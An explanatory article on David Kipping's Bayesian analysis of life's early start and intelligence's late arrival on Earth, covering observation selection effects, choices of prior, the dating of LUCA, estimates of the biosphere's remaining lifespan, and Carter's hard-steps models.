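# Kipping's Bayesian analysis of life's early start and intelligence's late arrival

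## Why life's early start may say little about how easily life begins

Earth has had oceans for about 4.4 billion years and life for most of that time, but beings able to work out these dates appeared only in the last few million years. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) asked what the dates imply about how readily life, and then intelligence, would arise again if Earth's history restarted from the same conditions. By intelligence he meant observers who could do this sort of analysis, by dating the first traces of life and estimating how long their planet will stay habitable. He found that the dates are roughly three or more times as probable if life starts quickly as if it starts slowly. They also favour intelligence being rare, but only at odds of 3:2.

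Life's early start seems to suggest that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is a probable event, since improbable events usually take a long time to happen. Zircon crystals record liquid water on Earth 4.404 billion years ago (Gya), and the oldest undisputed microfossils, from Western Australia, are 3.465 billion years old. "As soon as conditions permit, up it pops!" the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *The SETI Debate*, though he conceded that he had only one planet to go on. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) uses the same inference to support the idea that life may emerge fast on habitable planets around other stars.

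If life starts late on a planet, observers might not have time to evolve there. Suppose that evolution always needs about 4 billion years (Gyr) to get from the first cells to observers, and that a planet like Earth stays habitable for about 5 Gyr. Observers can then appear only if life begins within the first 1 Gyr. They will therefore find that life began early on their planet, whether it begins on nine planets in ten or on one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can look back only on histories that produced observers.

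*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) illustrates the point with dates from Earth's history. If intelligence typically takes 3.7 Gyr to evolve, and the brightening Sun will cause the biosphere to collapse about 0.9 Gyr from now, life had to begin by 2.8 Gya to lead to observers. The earliest it could have begun was about 4.4 Gya, when the oceans formed. Fossils from Greenland date life to 3.7 Gya, close to the middle of that range, so its timing is unsurprising. The argument loses its force if intelligence evolves quickly. If 1 Gyr were enough, life could have begun at any time in the first 4 Gyr of a 5 Gyr window and still led to observers, so a start in the first half-billion years would again suggest that life begins easily.

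### A constant-rate model

Weighing the effect takes a model of how long life needs to begin. Most quantitative treatments use the simplest one, a Poisson process, in which the chance of success is the same at every moment whatever has gone before. A single number fixes it: the rate λ, the expected number of successes per Gyr. The chance of no success during a time t is exp(−λt), so the chance of at least one is

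1 − exp(−λt).

If life starts at an average rate of 1 per Gyr, the probability that it starts at least once is 63% over 1 Gyr and 95% over 3 Gyr. At 0.01 per Gyr, the probabilities are about 1% and 3%.

The model treats abiogenesis as a black box, although it is thought to have been a long chain of chemical reactions, perhaps with several possible routes. The rate for life, λ_L, is zero until the planet becomes habitable and has a fixed value from then on. Kipping built on Spiegel and Turner's 2012 paper, *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, which defends this simplification by arguing that too little is known about life's origin to justify a more elaborate model.

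Bayesian statistics then compares hypotheses about the rate. Take a fast one, with λ_L at 5 per Gyr, and a slow one, with λ_L at 0.01. The probabilities one gives them before looking at the evidence are the prior, and their ratio is the prior odds. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. If the evidence is that life began within 0.5 Gyr of Earth's becoming habitable, the likelihood is 92% on the fast hypothesis and 0.5% on the slow one. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor, about 184, and

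posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Someone who started at even odds would end up 184 to 1 in favour of a fast origin.

That calculation ignores the selection effect. If observers need 4 of the 5 Gyr, they exist only where life began in the first 1 Gyr. The relevant probability is therefore that life began in the first half of that 1 Gyr, given that it began within it. This is still 92% under the fast hypothesis but rises to 50% under the slow one, because a rare event known to have happened in some interval is about equally likely to have happened at any point in it. The Bayes factor falls from 184 to 1.8. Someone who started at even odds is now 65% confident in a fast origin, and someone who started at 100 to 1 against it is still at about 54 to 1 against.

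### How much of the optimism came from the prior

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, quantified the optimistic inference. They compared Earth to a gambler who buys a ticket in a daily lottery with an unknown chance q of winning each day. An early win suggests that q is not tiny. They allowed for selection by drawing the gambler from a group whose members all won within N days, just as Earth necessarily belongs to the planets on which life began. Each "day" stood for 600 million years, their rough upper limit on how long life took to begin on Earth, so Earth won on the first day. Setting N at 2, or about 1.2 billion years, they concluded with 95% confidence that life begins within that time on more than 13% of planets with the same q as Earth.

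The physicist V. V. Flambaum, in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."*, objected that if ten or so crucial steps separate the first organisms from humans, life had to begin quickly to leave time for the later steps. A quick start would then be hardly any evidence of how probable life is. In their reply, *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis* (2003), Lineweaver and Davis argued that observers must find that life began long ago, but not necessarily that it began quickly. Had life taken 1 Gyr longer to begin, people would be asking the same question on an Earth 5.6 billion years old. This argument works only if Earth stays habitable long enough to allow the delay. Lineweaver and Davis estimated that 2 ± 1 Gyr of habitable time remains, but the 0.9 Gyr that Kipping adopted in 2020 is slightly too short for their example. Lineweaver and Davis accepted that their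 inference would fail if observers required a rapid start.

A bigger problem with the 13% limit was that it came mostly from the prior. For N = 2 their likelihood simplifies to 1/(2 − q), which rises from one half when q is close to zero to 1 when life is certain. The evidence therefore favours certainty over extreme rarity by only a factor of two, which is far too little to exclude rare life. The prior made all values of q from 0 to 1 equally probable, which left only a 5% chance that q lies below 0.05. That alone puts the 95% lower limit on the chance of winning within two days at about 10%. Including the early start of life on Earth raised the limit only from 10% to 13%.

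Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced the confident conclusion to this uniform prior. The prior treats a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 as exactly as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, and it gives almost no weight to probabilities around one in a million, even though it seems to express ignorance. Brewer called the assumption unwitting, which is a little unfair because Lineweaver and Davis state the uniform prior in their appendix. However, they varied N in their tests, but never the prior.

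Brewer worked with the expected waiting time for life, 1/λ_L, and adopted a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten. He took life to have begun 0.25 Gyr into a span of 4.3 Gyr. The likelihood peaks at a waiting time of about 0.25 Gyr, then falls and levels off at about a sixth of its peak, however long the wait. It levels off because expected waits of ten billion and a trillion years lead to almost the same prediction. In both cases, given that life began in time for us, it was about equally likely to begin at any point in the span. The chance of a start in the first 0.25 Gyr is then about 6%, which is low but not extremely low. Because the likelihood never drops to zero, Brewer could not set a 95% limit without an independent ceiling on the waiting time. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, rederived the problem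 from a more general theory of selection effects and again found that life's early start does not rule out very low rates.

### How far the early date can move the odds

Spiegel and Turner made the role of the selection effect explicit. Let Δt1 be the time from Earth's becoming habitable to the earliest evidence of life, and Δt2 the longest time life could have taken while still leaving room for observers to evolve by now. Their likelihood is

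[1 − exp(−λ_L Δt1)] / [1 − exp(−λ_L Δt2)].

The likelihood is the fraction of Earth-like planets on which life begins as early as it did here, divided by the fraction on which it begins early enough for observers. At very high rates both fractions are close to 1, so the likelihood is too. At very low rates the likelihood approaches Δt1/Δt2. The Bayes factor for a very high rate against a very low one is therefore Δt2/Δt1, and no statistical method can get more evidence from the date. Spiegel and Turner calculated this factor for four sets of assumptions.

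| Scenario | Time intelligence needs (Gyr) | Δt1 (Gyr) | Δt2 (Gyr) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 1 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 300 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 15 |
| Conservative, conditions for abiogenesis end early | 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Conservative, intelligence evolves slowly | 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 10 gives no strong reason to prefer either hypothesis. The optimistic case just passes this threshold. Only the hypothetical case is well above it, and that case requires life to have begun within 10 million years of the first suitable conditions, for which there is no direct evidence. In the conservative cases, the early start gives practically no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

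Even these figures may overstate the evidence. Spiegel and Turner assumed that intelligence is equally likely to appear whenever life begins, as long as life begins before the deadline. More realistically, an earlier start makes intelligence more likely because it has more time to evolve. Observers would then find themselves mostly on planets where life began early, so Earth's early start would be weaker evidence that life begins easily. The rate at which life begins presumably also differs from planet to planet. Observers are then more likely to arise where the rate is high, which makes Earth a poor guide to the average.

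They went on to show what three different priors do with the optimistic case, letting λ_L range up to 1,000 per Gyr. A prior uniform in λ_L gives a 99.9% probability to rates above 1 per Gyr before any evidence comes in. A prior uniform in 1/λ_L, with waiting times of up to 1,000 Gyr, gives about 99.9% to rates below 1 per Gyr. A Bayes factor of 15 barely dents either, and two people who began with these priors would both come away confident, in opposite directions. The log-uniform prior, which Spiegel and Turner preferred, is the only one of the three that lets the evidence show. With a lower limit of 0.001 per Gyr it starts at even odds on whether the rate exceeds 1 per Gyr, and they report a posterior probability of 12% that it does not. (Their stated inputs actually give about 9%.)

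That figure depends on the lower limit, which nobody knows how to set. Spiegel and Turner also tried 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²² per Gyr, which correspond roughly to life arising once in the galaxy and once in the observable universe. With the upper limit unchanged, the probability of a rate below 1 per Gyr rises to about 24% for the first and 38% for the second.

The priors drew most of the attention, but the Bayes factor also depends heavily on how long intelligence takes to arise. Spiegel and Turner did not estimate this time but fixed it at 1, 2 or 3.1 Gyr to test its effect. If it rises from 1 to 3.1 Gyr and everything else in the optimistic case stays the same, Δt2 shrinks from 3.0 to 0.9 Gyr and the Bayes factor drops from 15 to 4.5. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, replaced the fixed values with a range, letting the latest workable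 start for life fall anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 Gyr after Earth became habitable, but the only date they used as data was that of the earliest life. The date when intelligence arrived on Earth bears directly on how long intelligence takes. In 2020 Kipping gave intelligence its own unknown rate, λ_I, and inferred both rates together from the two dates.

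## The two-stage model and the odds that life starts quickly

Kipping's model has two waiting times. Life begins after a time t_L, at the constant rate λ_L, and only then can intelligence start to evolve, which takes a further time t_I at the constant rate λ_I. Both have to happen within the habitable window T. For any pair of times that add up to less than T, the probability is proportional to

λ_L λ_I exp(−λ_L t_L − λ_I t_I),

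and for all other pairs it is zero. That cut-off accounts for the selection effect, since it leaves only histories that produce observers.

Kipping assumed that humans were the first beings on Earth to meet his definition of intelligence. Counting from the first hominids rather than the first radio broadcasts changes t_I by several million years at most, which is negligible next to 4 billion.

The window opens 4.404 Gya, the date of the zircons that record liquid water. It closes when plants die out, because animals depend on them for food and oxygen. As the Sun brightens, rocks weather faster and draw carbon dioxide out of the air, until even the plants that need the least of it starve. Kipping used a 1992 estimate by Caldeira and Kasting that this will happen 0.9 Gyr from now. The window's length is therefore T = 4.404 + 0.9 = 5.304 Gyr.

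Nobody can measure t_L directly, because life must be older than its oldest known trace. Kipping therefore used t'_L, the time from the opening of the window to that trace, and tried two values. The first, 0.939 Gyr, comes from undisputed microfossils. The second, 0.304 Gyr, comes from a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon. The zircon contains carbon with unusually little of the heavy isotope carbon-13, as carbon from living things does, but the source of that carbon is controversial. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, cautions that interpretations of the early record must allow for non-biological influences.

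### Four extreme models and a triangle

Kipping compared four extreme cases, in which life starts quickly or slowly and intelligence then evolves quickly or slowly. "Quickly" means that the typical wait is far shorter than it was on Earth, and "slowly" means that it is far longer.

Fast intelligence can be ruled out. If intelligence typically took 0.2 Gyr to evolve, the chance of waiting more than 4.1 Gyr for it would be about one in a billion, and the chance approaches zero at higher rates. Fast life remains possible because life may have begun long before the earliest trace geologists have found. The analysis therefore compares fast life with slow life, with slow intelligence in both cases.

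Simple geometry gives the Bayes factor. Each possible history is a point on a graph with t_L on the horizontal axis and t_I on the vertical axis. The points that satisfy t_L + t_I < T fill a triangle of area T²/2. If both rates are tiny, every point in the triangle is equally probable, because a rare event is about equally likely to happen at any moment. On Earth, life began between 0 and t'_L, and intelligence took between t'_I and t'_I + t'_L, so the evidence corresponds to a small square within the triangle with sides of length t'_L. The probability of the evidence is the square's area divided by the triangle's, which is 2t'_L²/T².

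If life is fast, t_L is practically zero and only t_I can vary. With slow intelligence, t_I is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, so the probability of the evidence is t'_L/T. (One version of the 2020 paper misprints this as 2t'_L/T in its appendix, although the general formula printed just above it gives t'_L/T.) Dividing the two probabilities gives

Bayes factor = T/(2t'_L).

For the zircon carbon, the evidence has a probability of 5.7% if life starts quickly and 0.66% if it starts slowly, a ratio of 8.7. The formula for this ratio has the same form as Spiegel and Turner's Δt2/Δt1, but uses half the habitable window where they had to assume a deadline.

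For the microfossils the square is larger, and its top corner sticks out of the triangle by a sliver. Removing the sliver changes the formula to

T t'_L / [4(T − t'_I)t'_L − 2t'_L² − (T − t'_I)²],

which gives 2.83 instead of 2.82. Even this small correction is unnecessary if one uses the fact that intelligence has arrived now. The two waiting times must then add up to 4.404 Gyr, which confines Earth to a diagonal of the square, and on the diagonal the ratio is exactly T/(2t'_L) for both dates.

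These figures assume that intelligence is slow. If it is faster, life can start late and still lead to observers, so an early start is more surprising on the slow-life hypothesis and the Bayes factor rises. Kipping's formulas for the two cases combine to give

(T/t'_L) × [1/(1 − exp(−λ_I T)) − 1/(λ_I T)].

The term in square brackets rises from one half when λ_I is very small towards 1 when it is large. The Bayes factor for the zircon carbon is therefore between 8.7 and 17.4, and about 14 if λ_I is 1 per Gyr. (On the diagonal it peaks at about 12 when λ_I is near 1.2 per Gyr, and it drops below 8.7 only when λ_I is above about 4 per Gyr, a rate that the long wait for intelligence already excludes.) Averaging over all values of λ_I raises Kipping's two results only slightly, to about 9.6 and 3.1, because most of the weight is on low values of λ_I.

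In Columbia News' *New Study Estimates the Odds of Life and Intelligence Emerging*, Kipping estimated that life is at least nine times as likely to be common as rare. That figure depends on the disputed carbon evidence. Using only the undisputed microfossils lowers it to about three times.

### The 2025 update

In 2025 Kipping put a new date into the same formula, taken from *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024). That paper estimates that this ancestor of all life now on Earth, known as LUCA, lived about 4.2 Gya. LUCA was not the first organism. By the paper's reconstruction, it had about 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, and it lived among other microbes. Its date, like a fossil's, is therefore a time by which life had already begun.

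That makes t'_L 0.204 Gyr and the Bayes factor 13.0, with a 68% range of 9.9 to 18.4 from the uncertainty in LUCA's age. Kipping called this the first formally strong evidence for a rapid origin, since the Bayes factor exceeds the conventional threshold of 10. The table shows how the result depends on the evidence for early life and on how long plants have left. The last column uses 1.86 Gyr, a more recent estimate than Caldeira and Kasting's.

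| Earliest evidence of life | Date (Gya) | t'_L (Gyr) | Bayes factor, 0.9 Gyr left | Bayes factor, 1.86 Gyr left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Layered structures (stromatolites), Greenland | 3.7 | 0.704 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Carbon in zircon | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| LUCA | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13.0 | 15.4 |

Kipping then tried to bring the odds back below 10. Varying T was not enough. Earth is still habitable, so T is at least 4.404 Gyr, and over that range the minimum of his formula is 11.3 (10.8 on the diagonal). He also considered whether an earlier civilization arose on Earth and left no trace. If it lived in the Carboniferous, 350 million years ago, the minimum is 10.4, and if it lived during the Cambrian explosion, 535 million years ago, the minimum is 10.0. Those two minima are a little too low because they occur at values of T below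 4.404 Gyr.

Life might also have begun on Mars and travelled to Earth. Mars is smaller and would have cooled sooner, so Kipping took 4.50 Gya as the earliest time life could have started there. This lengthens t'_L to 0.3 Gyr and lowers the Bayes factor to 9.0, or 10.5 if plants have 1.8 Gyr left. He dismissed an origin around another star. Interstellar objects hit Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all of them would have to carry life for one to have seeded Earth in time.

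All these tests keep LUCA's date fixed at 4.2 Gya, and that date matters more than anything Kipping varied. With T at 5.304 Gyr, the Bayes factor reaches 10 only if life existed by about 4.14 Gya.

### How well the LUCA date has held up

Moody and colleagues dated LUCA with a molecular clock, which uses fossils and chemical traces of known age to convert genetic differences between living species into time. They chose genes that had duplicated before LUCA. Both copies passed down through the same lineages, so LUCA and many later branchings appear twice in each family tree, and each dated fossil can calibrate the clock in two places. With five such sets of genes and 13 calibrations, one version of the clock put LUCA at 4.18–4.33 Gya and another at 4.09–4.32 Gya. Their composite range was wider, at 3.94–4.52 Gya. The Bayes factor falls to 8.4 if LUCA lived at 4.09 Gya and to 5.7 if it lived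 at 3.94 Gya.

The clock also needed a maximum age. The team used the Moon-forming impact, at about 4.51 Gya, because it would have sterilized the planet. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*, found that similar limits matter a great deal. The enzymes they studied, which match amino acids to the genetic code, began to diversify before LUCA. When they removed the tight limit on the age of the enzymes' family trees but kept the date for LUCA, the trees were estimated to be far older than Earth.

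Douglas and colleagues traced part of the problem to the assumption that proteins have always used the same 20 amino acids. Early proteins probably used fewer, and each addition to the code would have caused a burst of changes, leading a standard clock to overestimate the time that had passed. In simulations with one such addition, the standard method made the trees 21% too old on average. Correcting for a single addition in the real data had a smaller and less consistent effect, bringing four of seven trees up to 3.7% closer to Earth's age but pushing two further away. They did not produce a new date for LUCA, but they argued that early life probably evolved quickly and in bursts. If so, standard estimates of LUCA's age are also too old, and a younger LUCA would weaken Kipping's result.

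Later work has used the 4.2 Gya date more than tested it. *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World*, from September 2026, adopts the date and puts the beginning of RNA-based life about 130 million years earlier. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, from June 2026, is more cautious and starts its analysis by allowing LUCA any date from 4.4 to 3.5 Gya. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* provides a more indirect check by dating the last common ancestor of bacteria to 4.0 to 3.5 Gya. LUCA must be older than that, but this alone guarantees a Bayes factor of only about 3 to 7. The same paper notes that very old stromatolites are not necessarily biological, which also casts some doubt on the Greenland date.

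*A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* (Goldman and Becerra, 2024) called dating LUCA complex and uncertain, and Moody told Quanta Magazine that he expected others to prove parts of the analysis wrong. Kipping also made his result conditional on the date. For now, odds of 13 to 1 are a reasonable central figure if one accepts molecular clocks this far back, while undisputed fossils still support odds of about 3 to 1.

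### How long the biosphere has left

Estimates of the other input, T, have mostly moved in Kipping's favour. In 1982 Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that plants would survive only another 0.1 Gyr, because they assumed that photosynthesis would fail once carbon dioxide fell below 150 parts per million. Caldeira and Kasting's estimate was 0.9 Gyr, because some plants, including maize and many grasses, can survive on 10 parts per million.

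Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, doubled that estimate to between 1.6 and 1.86 Gyr. If weathering depends only weakly on temperature, as recent data suggest, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even recovers for a time, so plants eventually die of heat instead of starvation. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added seafloor weathering and random changes in volcanic activity. Strong seafloor weathering shortened the lifetime by about 0.3 Gyr, but more than 1 Gyr remained likely. Plants usually died within 0.8 Gyr only when volcanic emissions varied much more than they seem to have over the past billion years.

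These results came from simple climate models. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional model and found that the simple models had overestimated the warming from a brighter Sun. If carbon dioxide falls steeply, plants last another 1.35 Gyr if they need the usual minimum of 10 parts per million, or 1.84 Gyr if some can survive on 1 part per million. If carbon dioxide stays constant, heat kills the last land plants after 1.87 Gyr.

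If Earth stays habitable for longer, an early start is stronger evidence that life starts quickly, because life could have begun later and still led to observers. Extending the habitable future from 0.9 to 1.86 Gyr raises the Bayes factor by only 18%, whereas using LUCA instead of the microfossils to date life's start multiplies it by 4.6. Zhu and colleagues note that the longer lifespan would raise the odds based on the zircon carbon to about 10 to 1 even without LUCA, but the carbon would still have to be biological.

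### From the Bayes factor to a conclusion

Kipping presented his result as one that people with wildly different priors could accept, which is true of the Bayes factor but not of the posterior odds. Someone who starts at even odds ends up 93% confident that life starts quickly, but someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 against still thinks it improbable, at about 77 to 1 against.

Chemistry might one day supply the prior. In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) estimated how hard it would be to assemble a protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell, in 500 million years. Endres put the protocell's information content at about a billion bits, based mainly on the size of a computer program that simulates a very simple bacterium. A fast origin looks easy on this estimate, because chemistry would have to accumulate only about 2 bits per year, while the molecules in a prebiotic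 pool might provide 100 bits per second if none went to waste.

However, the calculation assumes steady progress. If chemistry gains and loses information at random, and keeps moving in one direction for only a year at a time, the protocell takes about 10¹⁷ years. To finish in 500 million years, it would have to keep moving in one direction for 250 million years. Someone convinced by either the steady or the random version would hold a view too strong for Kipping's factor of 13 to change much. Endres called the estimates "crude at best". They are also a poor source for an independent prior, because Endres based the 500 million years on Kipping's two dates for early life and set the speed of the random process to match.

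The dates also don't rule out any rate of abiogenesis, however low. The likelihood stays above zero, as it does in the simplified version that Brewer and colleagues derive. With the LUCA date, it levels off at one thirteenth of its value for fast abiogenesis as the rate falls.

Kipping also compared only the extremes, leaving out the rates in between. He argued that the laws of nature are unlikely to be so finely tuned that life begins in about half of all reruns of Earth's history. But many of the omitted rates would not produce such even odds. At 1 per Gyr, life begins within the habitable window in 99.5% of reruns, though usually later than it did on Earth. The LUCA date favors fast life over this rate by 4.4 to 1, and this rate over slow life by only 3 to 1. Much of the factor of 13 therefore reflects the difference between very quick and fairly quick origins, and less of it bears on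 whether life would begin at all.

The constant rate may be the weakest assumption. Kipping defended it by pointing out that life itself caused much of the change in Earth's environment, so that change came after life began. But the young planet would have changed without life too, and the conditions that allow life to begin may not have lasted. If they ended after 0.5 Gyr, life had to start by then or not at all. An early start would then be unsurprising even if life is rare, and the Bayes factor for the LUCA date would fall from 13 to 2.3. None of the tests in the 2025 paper covers this case.

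The lower bound also depends on treating the evolution of intelligence as a single step. If it took several slow steps, as Flambaum supposed, the early start would be weaker evidence that life begins easily.

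## The odds that intelligence is rare, and the hard-steps models

The bound T/(2t'_L) on the odds for fast life needs no prior, because it compares two extremes that are both compatible with the dates. Kipping could not make the same comparison for intelligence, because the long wait on Earth rules out the fast extreme. He had to compare slow intelligence with an average over every possible rate, which requires a prior.

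### A prior for everyone

Kipping wanted an "objective" prior, one that everybody without information about the rates could adopt and so agree on the posterior. He first tried priors proportional to some power of the rate between a lower and an upper limit, as Spiegel and Turner had. He required the prior to give even odds that a process succeeds in more than half of all reruns of Earth's history, and the expected share of successful reruns to be one half. The log-uniform prior meets both requirements if the two limits are suitably paired. Only one other power he considered does so, and it excludes rates above about 1.5 per Gyr. But the posterior still depended on the lower limit, as Spiegel and Turner had found, so Kipping gave up on power-law priors.

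He put the prior on f instead, the fraction of reruns in which a process succeeds at least once within the habitable window:

f = 1 − exp(−λT).

Since f can only lie between 0 and 1, nobody has to choose limits. Kipping used the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to

1/√(f(1 − f)).

This prior treats success and failure symmetrically and gives extra weight to values of f near 0 and 1. The Haldane prior, a more extreme version without the square root, gives infinite weight to the two ends and does not lead to a usable posterior. As a check, Kipping also tried a uniform prior on f.

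How objective this prior is depends on how the experiment is defined. Jeffreys's rule derives a prior from the kind of data, and it yields Kipping's prior for an experiment that records only whether each rerun succeeds. But Earth's evidence consists of dates, and for waiting times with no deadline, the same rule yields the log-uniform prior that Kipping had just rejected. Half of the probability in the Jeffreys prior on f also lies between f = 15% and f = 85%, so the prior is less polarized than his argument for comparing only the extremes suggests.

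The choice of prior matters little for the origin of life, since both priors give nearly the same pair of averaged odds for fast life, about 9.6 and 3.1. The "more than 3 to 1" in the paper's summary rests on these averages, because the bound that holds for any prior is only 2.8.

### Why the odds for rare intelligence are only 3:2

If the zircon carbon marks life's start, the dates are 1.64 times as probable if intelligence evolves very slowly as they are on average over all rates. The uniform prior lowers this ratio to 1.47. If the microfossils mark life's start, the ratio is 1.57, or 1.42 with the uniform prior. Kipping rounded these ratios to betting odds of 3:2 that intelligence would rarely re-emerge.

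These are not odds of rare against common intelligence. The average includes the slow rates too, so slow intelligence is partly competing with itself.

A simpler calculation, which is not in Kipping's paper, shows why the factor stays so small. Suppose that life starts at once and that intelligence arrives a time t later. If intelligence is very slow, its arrival is equally likely at any moment in the window, so the probability density is 1/T. At a general rate λ, it is λ exp(−λt)/[1 − exp(−λT)]. Averaging this over a uniform prior on f gives ψ₁(1 + t/T)/T, where ψ₁ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The Bayes factor for slow intelligence against the average is therefore

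1/ψ₁(1 + t/T).

Earth's t/T is 0.83, which gives a factor of 1.39, close to Kipping's results for the uniform prior. Had humans arrived at the last moment of the window, the factor would still be only 1.55. The chance that intelligence arises in fewer than half of reruns goes from 50% before the evidence to 62% after it. One late arrival can never be strong evidence that intelligence is rare in this setting, because a single slow process is no more likely to finish late than early. The late date only counts against fast rates.

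### Carter's hard steps

A late arrival becomes more informative if intelligence needs several improbable transitions in a row. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed this in 1983, starting from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. The nuclear physics that sets a star's lifetime has no obvious connection to the pace of evolution. If observers typically evolved much faster than stars burn out, they should have appeared when Earth was much younger. Carter thought it implausible that the two timescales happened to match, which left the possibility that observers typically take far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce any, and the few that did would probably do so after a good part of their star's lifetime had passed.

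He modelled the path to observers as a chain of "hard steps", necessary transitions that each have an expected waiting time much longer than the habitable window. The chance of completing one such step within a time t is roughly proportional to t. For n steps it is proportional to tⁿ, so the probability density for completing the last one rises as tⁿ⁻¹. For one step the density is flat, while for five it rises with the fourth power of time. Among the rare planets that complete the chain, step k happens on average at

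kT/(n + 1),

and the time left at the end averages T/(n + 1), the same as the average gap between steps.

Carter at first expected Earth to stay habitable for about another 5 Gyr, which suggested only one or two hard steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. Caldeira and Kasting's estimate of 0.9 Gyr raises the number to about five. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter revised his figure to between four and eight, with a best fit of six if life began on Mars and five if it began on Earth. His six steps were the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sex, large animals and humans. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues note that versions of this list diverge. They concentrate on the genetic code and symbolic language, which is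 close to Carter's original pair.

Our arrival date is weaker evidence for the number of hard steps than these estimates suggest. The table applies Carter's formula to Kipping's window and to the longer one that follows from Graham and colleagues' estimate. The last two columns give the probability of our arrival date relative to its probability if there were only one hard step.

| Hard steps | Average time left in a 5.3 Gyr window (Gyr) | Relative probability, 0.9 Gyr left | Relative probability, 1.86 Gyr left |
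|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The five-step model is favored over the one-step model by at most 2.4 to 1, and with 1.86 Gyr left the advantage almost disappears. Carter wrote that two steps would be more likely if 2 Gyr or more remained. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that one earlier study found that four steps fit best, while another could not rule out twelve.

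Kipping's model has a single stage from life to intelligence, so it cannot produce Carter's late peak when life is fast. Extra steps would also weaken his case for fast life. If life and n − 1 later transitions with known dates were all hard, the Bayes factor for fast life over slow life would be T/(n t'_L), which equals Kipping's formula when n is 2. With five hard steps, the LUCA date gives a Bayes factor of 5.2 instead of 13, and the microfossils give 1.1 instead of 2.8.

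The time a hard step took does not indicate how hard it was. Hanson (1998) showed this in *The Great Filter* with an example about locks. A burglar has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five in time, the two easy locks take about as long as usual. The others take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, with another 0.24 hours left at the end. The last two locks therefore take the same average time, even though one is ten times as hard as the other. Similarly, the roughly 2 Gyr between the first cells and the first eukaryotes could mean that eukaryotes were improbable, but we can't use it to work out how improbable they were.

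Hanson counted roughly seven to nine hard steps in the fossil record and inferred that the window should close in about 0.3 Gyr. His count now looks too high, because in most cases current climate models predict that plant life will last at least another billion years. In another 1998 paper, on the rhythm of evolutionary transitions, he simulated the spacing of hard steps and got about four to seven steps, according to LessWrong's *great filter*.

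### Estimating the rates instead of the number of steps

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and tried to infer their number, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number and estimated how hard each step was. They gave each step's expected waiting time a log-uniform prior, ranging from the division time of a fast-growing bacterium to 10¹⁰ Gyr, and updated these priors using the dates of the transitions. The model otherwise works like Kipping's, but with more stages.

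The table shows the probability they gave to rates at which the whole chain has more than a 1% chance of finishing in time. The ranges reflect different dates for the first habitable conditions, life and sex. The last column gives the longest expected wait the prior could allow if half of the posterior probability were to fall on such rates.

| Transitions | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Cap that would raise the posterior weight to 50% |
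|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 3–7% | 63 Gyr |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2–0.6% | 16 Gyr |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03–0.3% | 10 Gyr |

The caps would have to be even lower, at about 16, 6 and 4 Gyr, to put half of the posterior on chains with more than a 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered such caps unrealistically strict and concluded that intelligent life is probably exceptionally rare.

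In both analyses, the dates rule out waits much shorter than Earth's but cannot distinguish a long wait from an extremely long one, even though this result sounds far more pessimistic than Kipping's 3:2 odds. Most of the 42% prior weight in the two-transition model came from very short waits, which the dates rule out. The prior's long tail makes up most of what remains, and it extends to 10¹⁰ Gyr because the modellers chose that limit.

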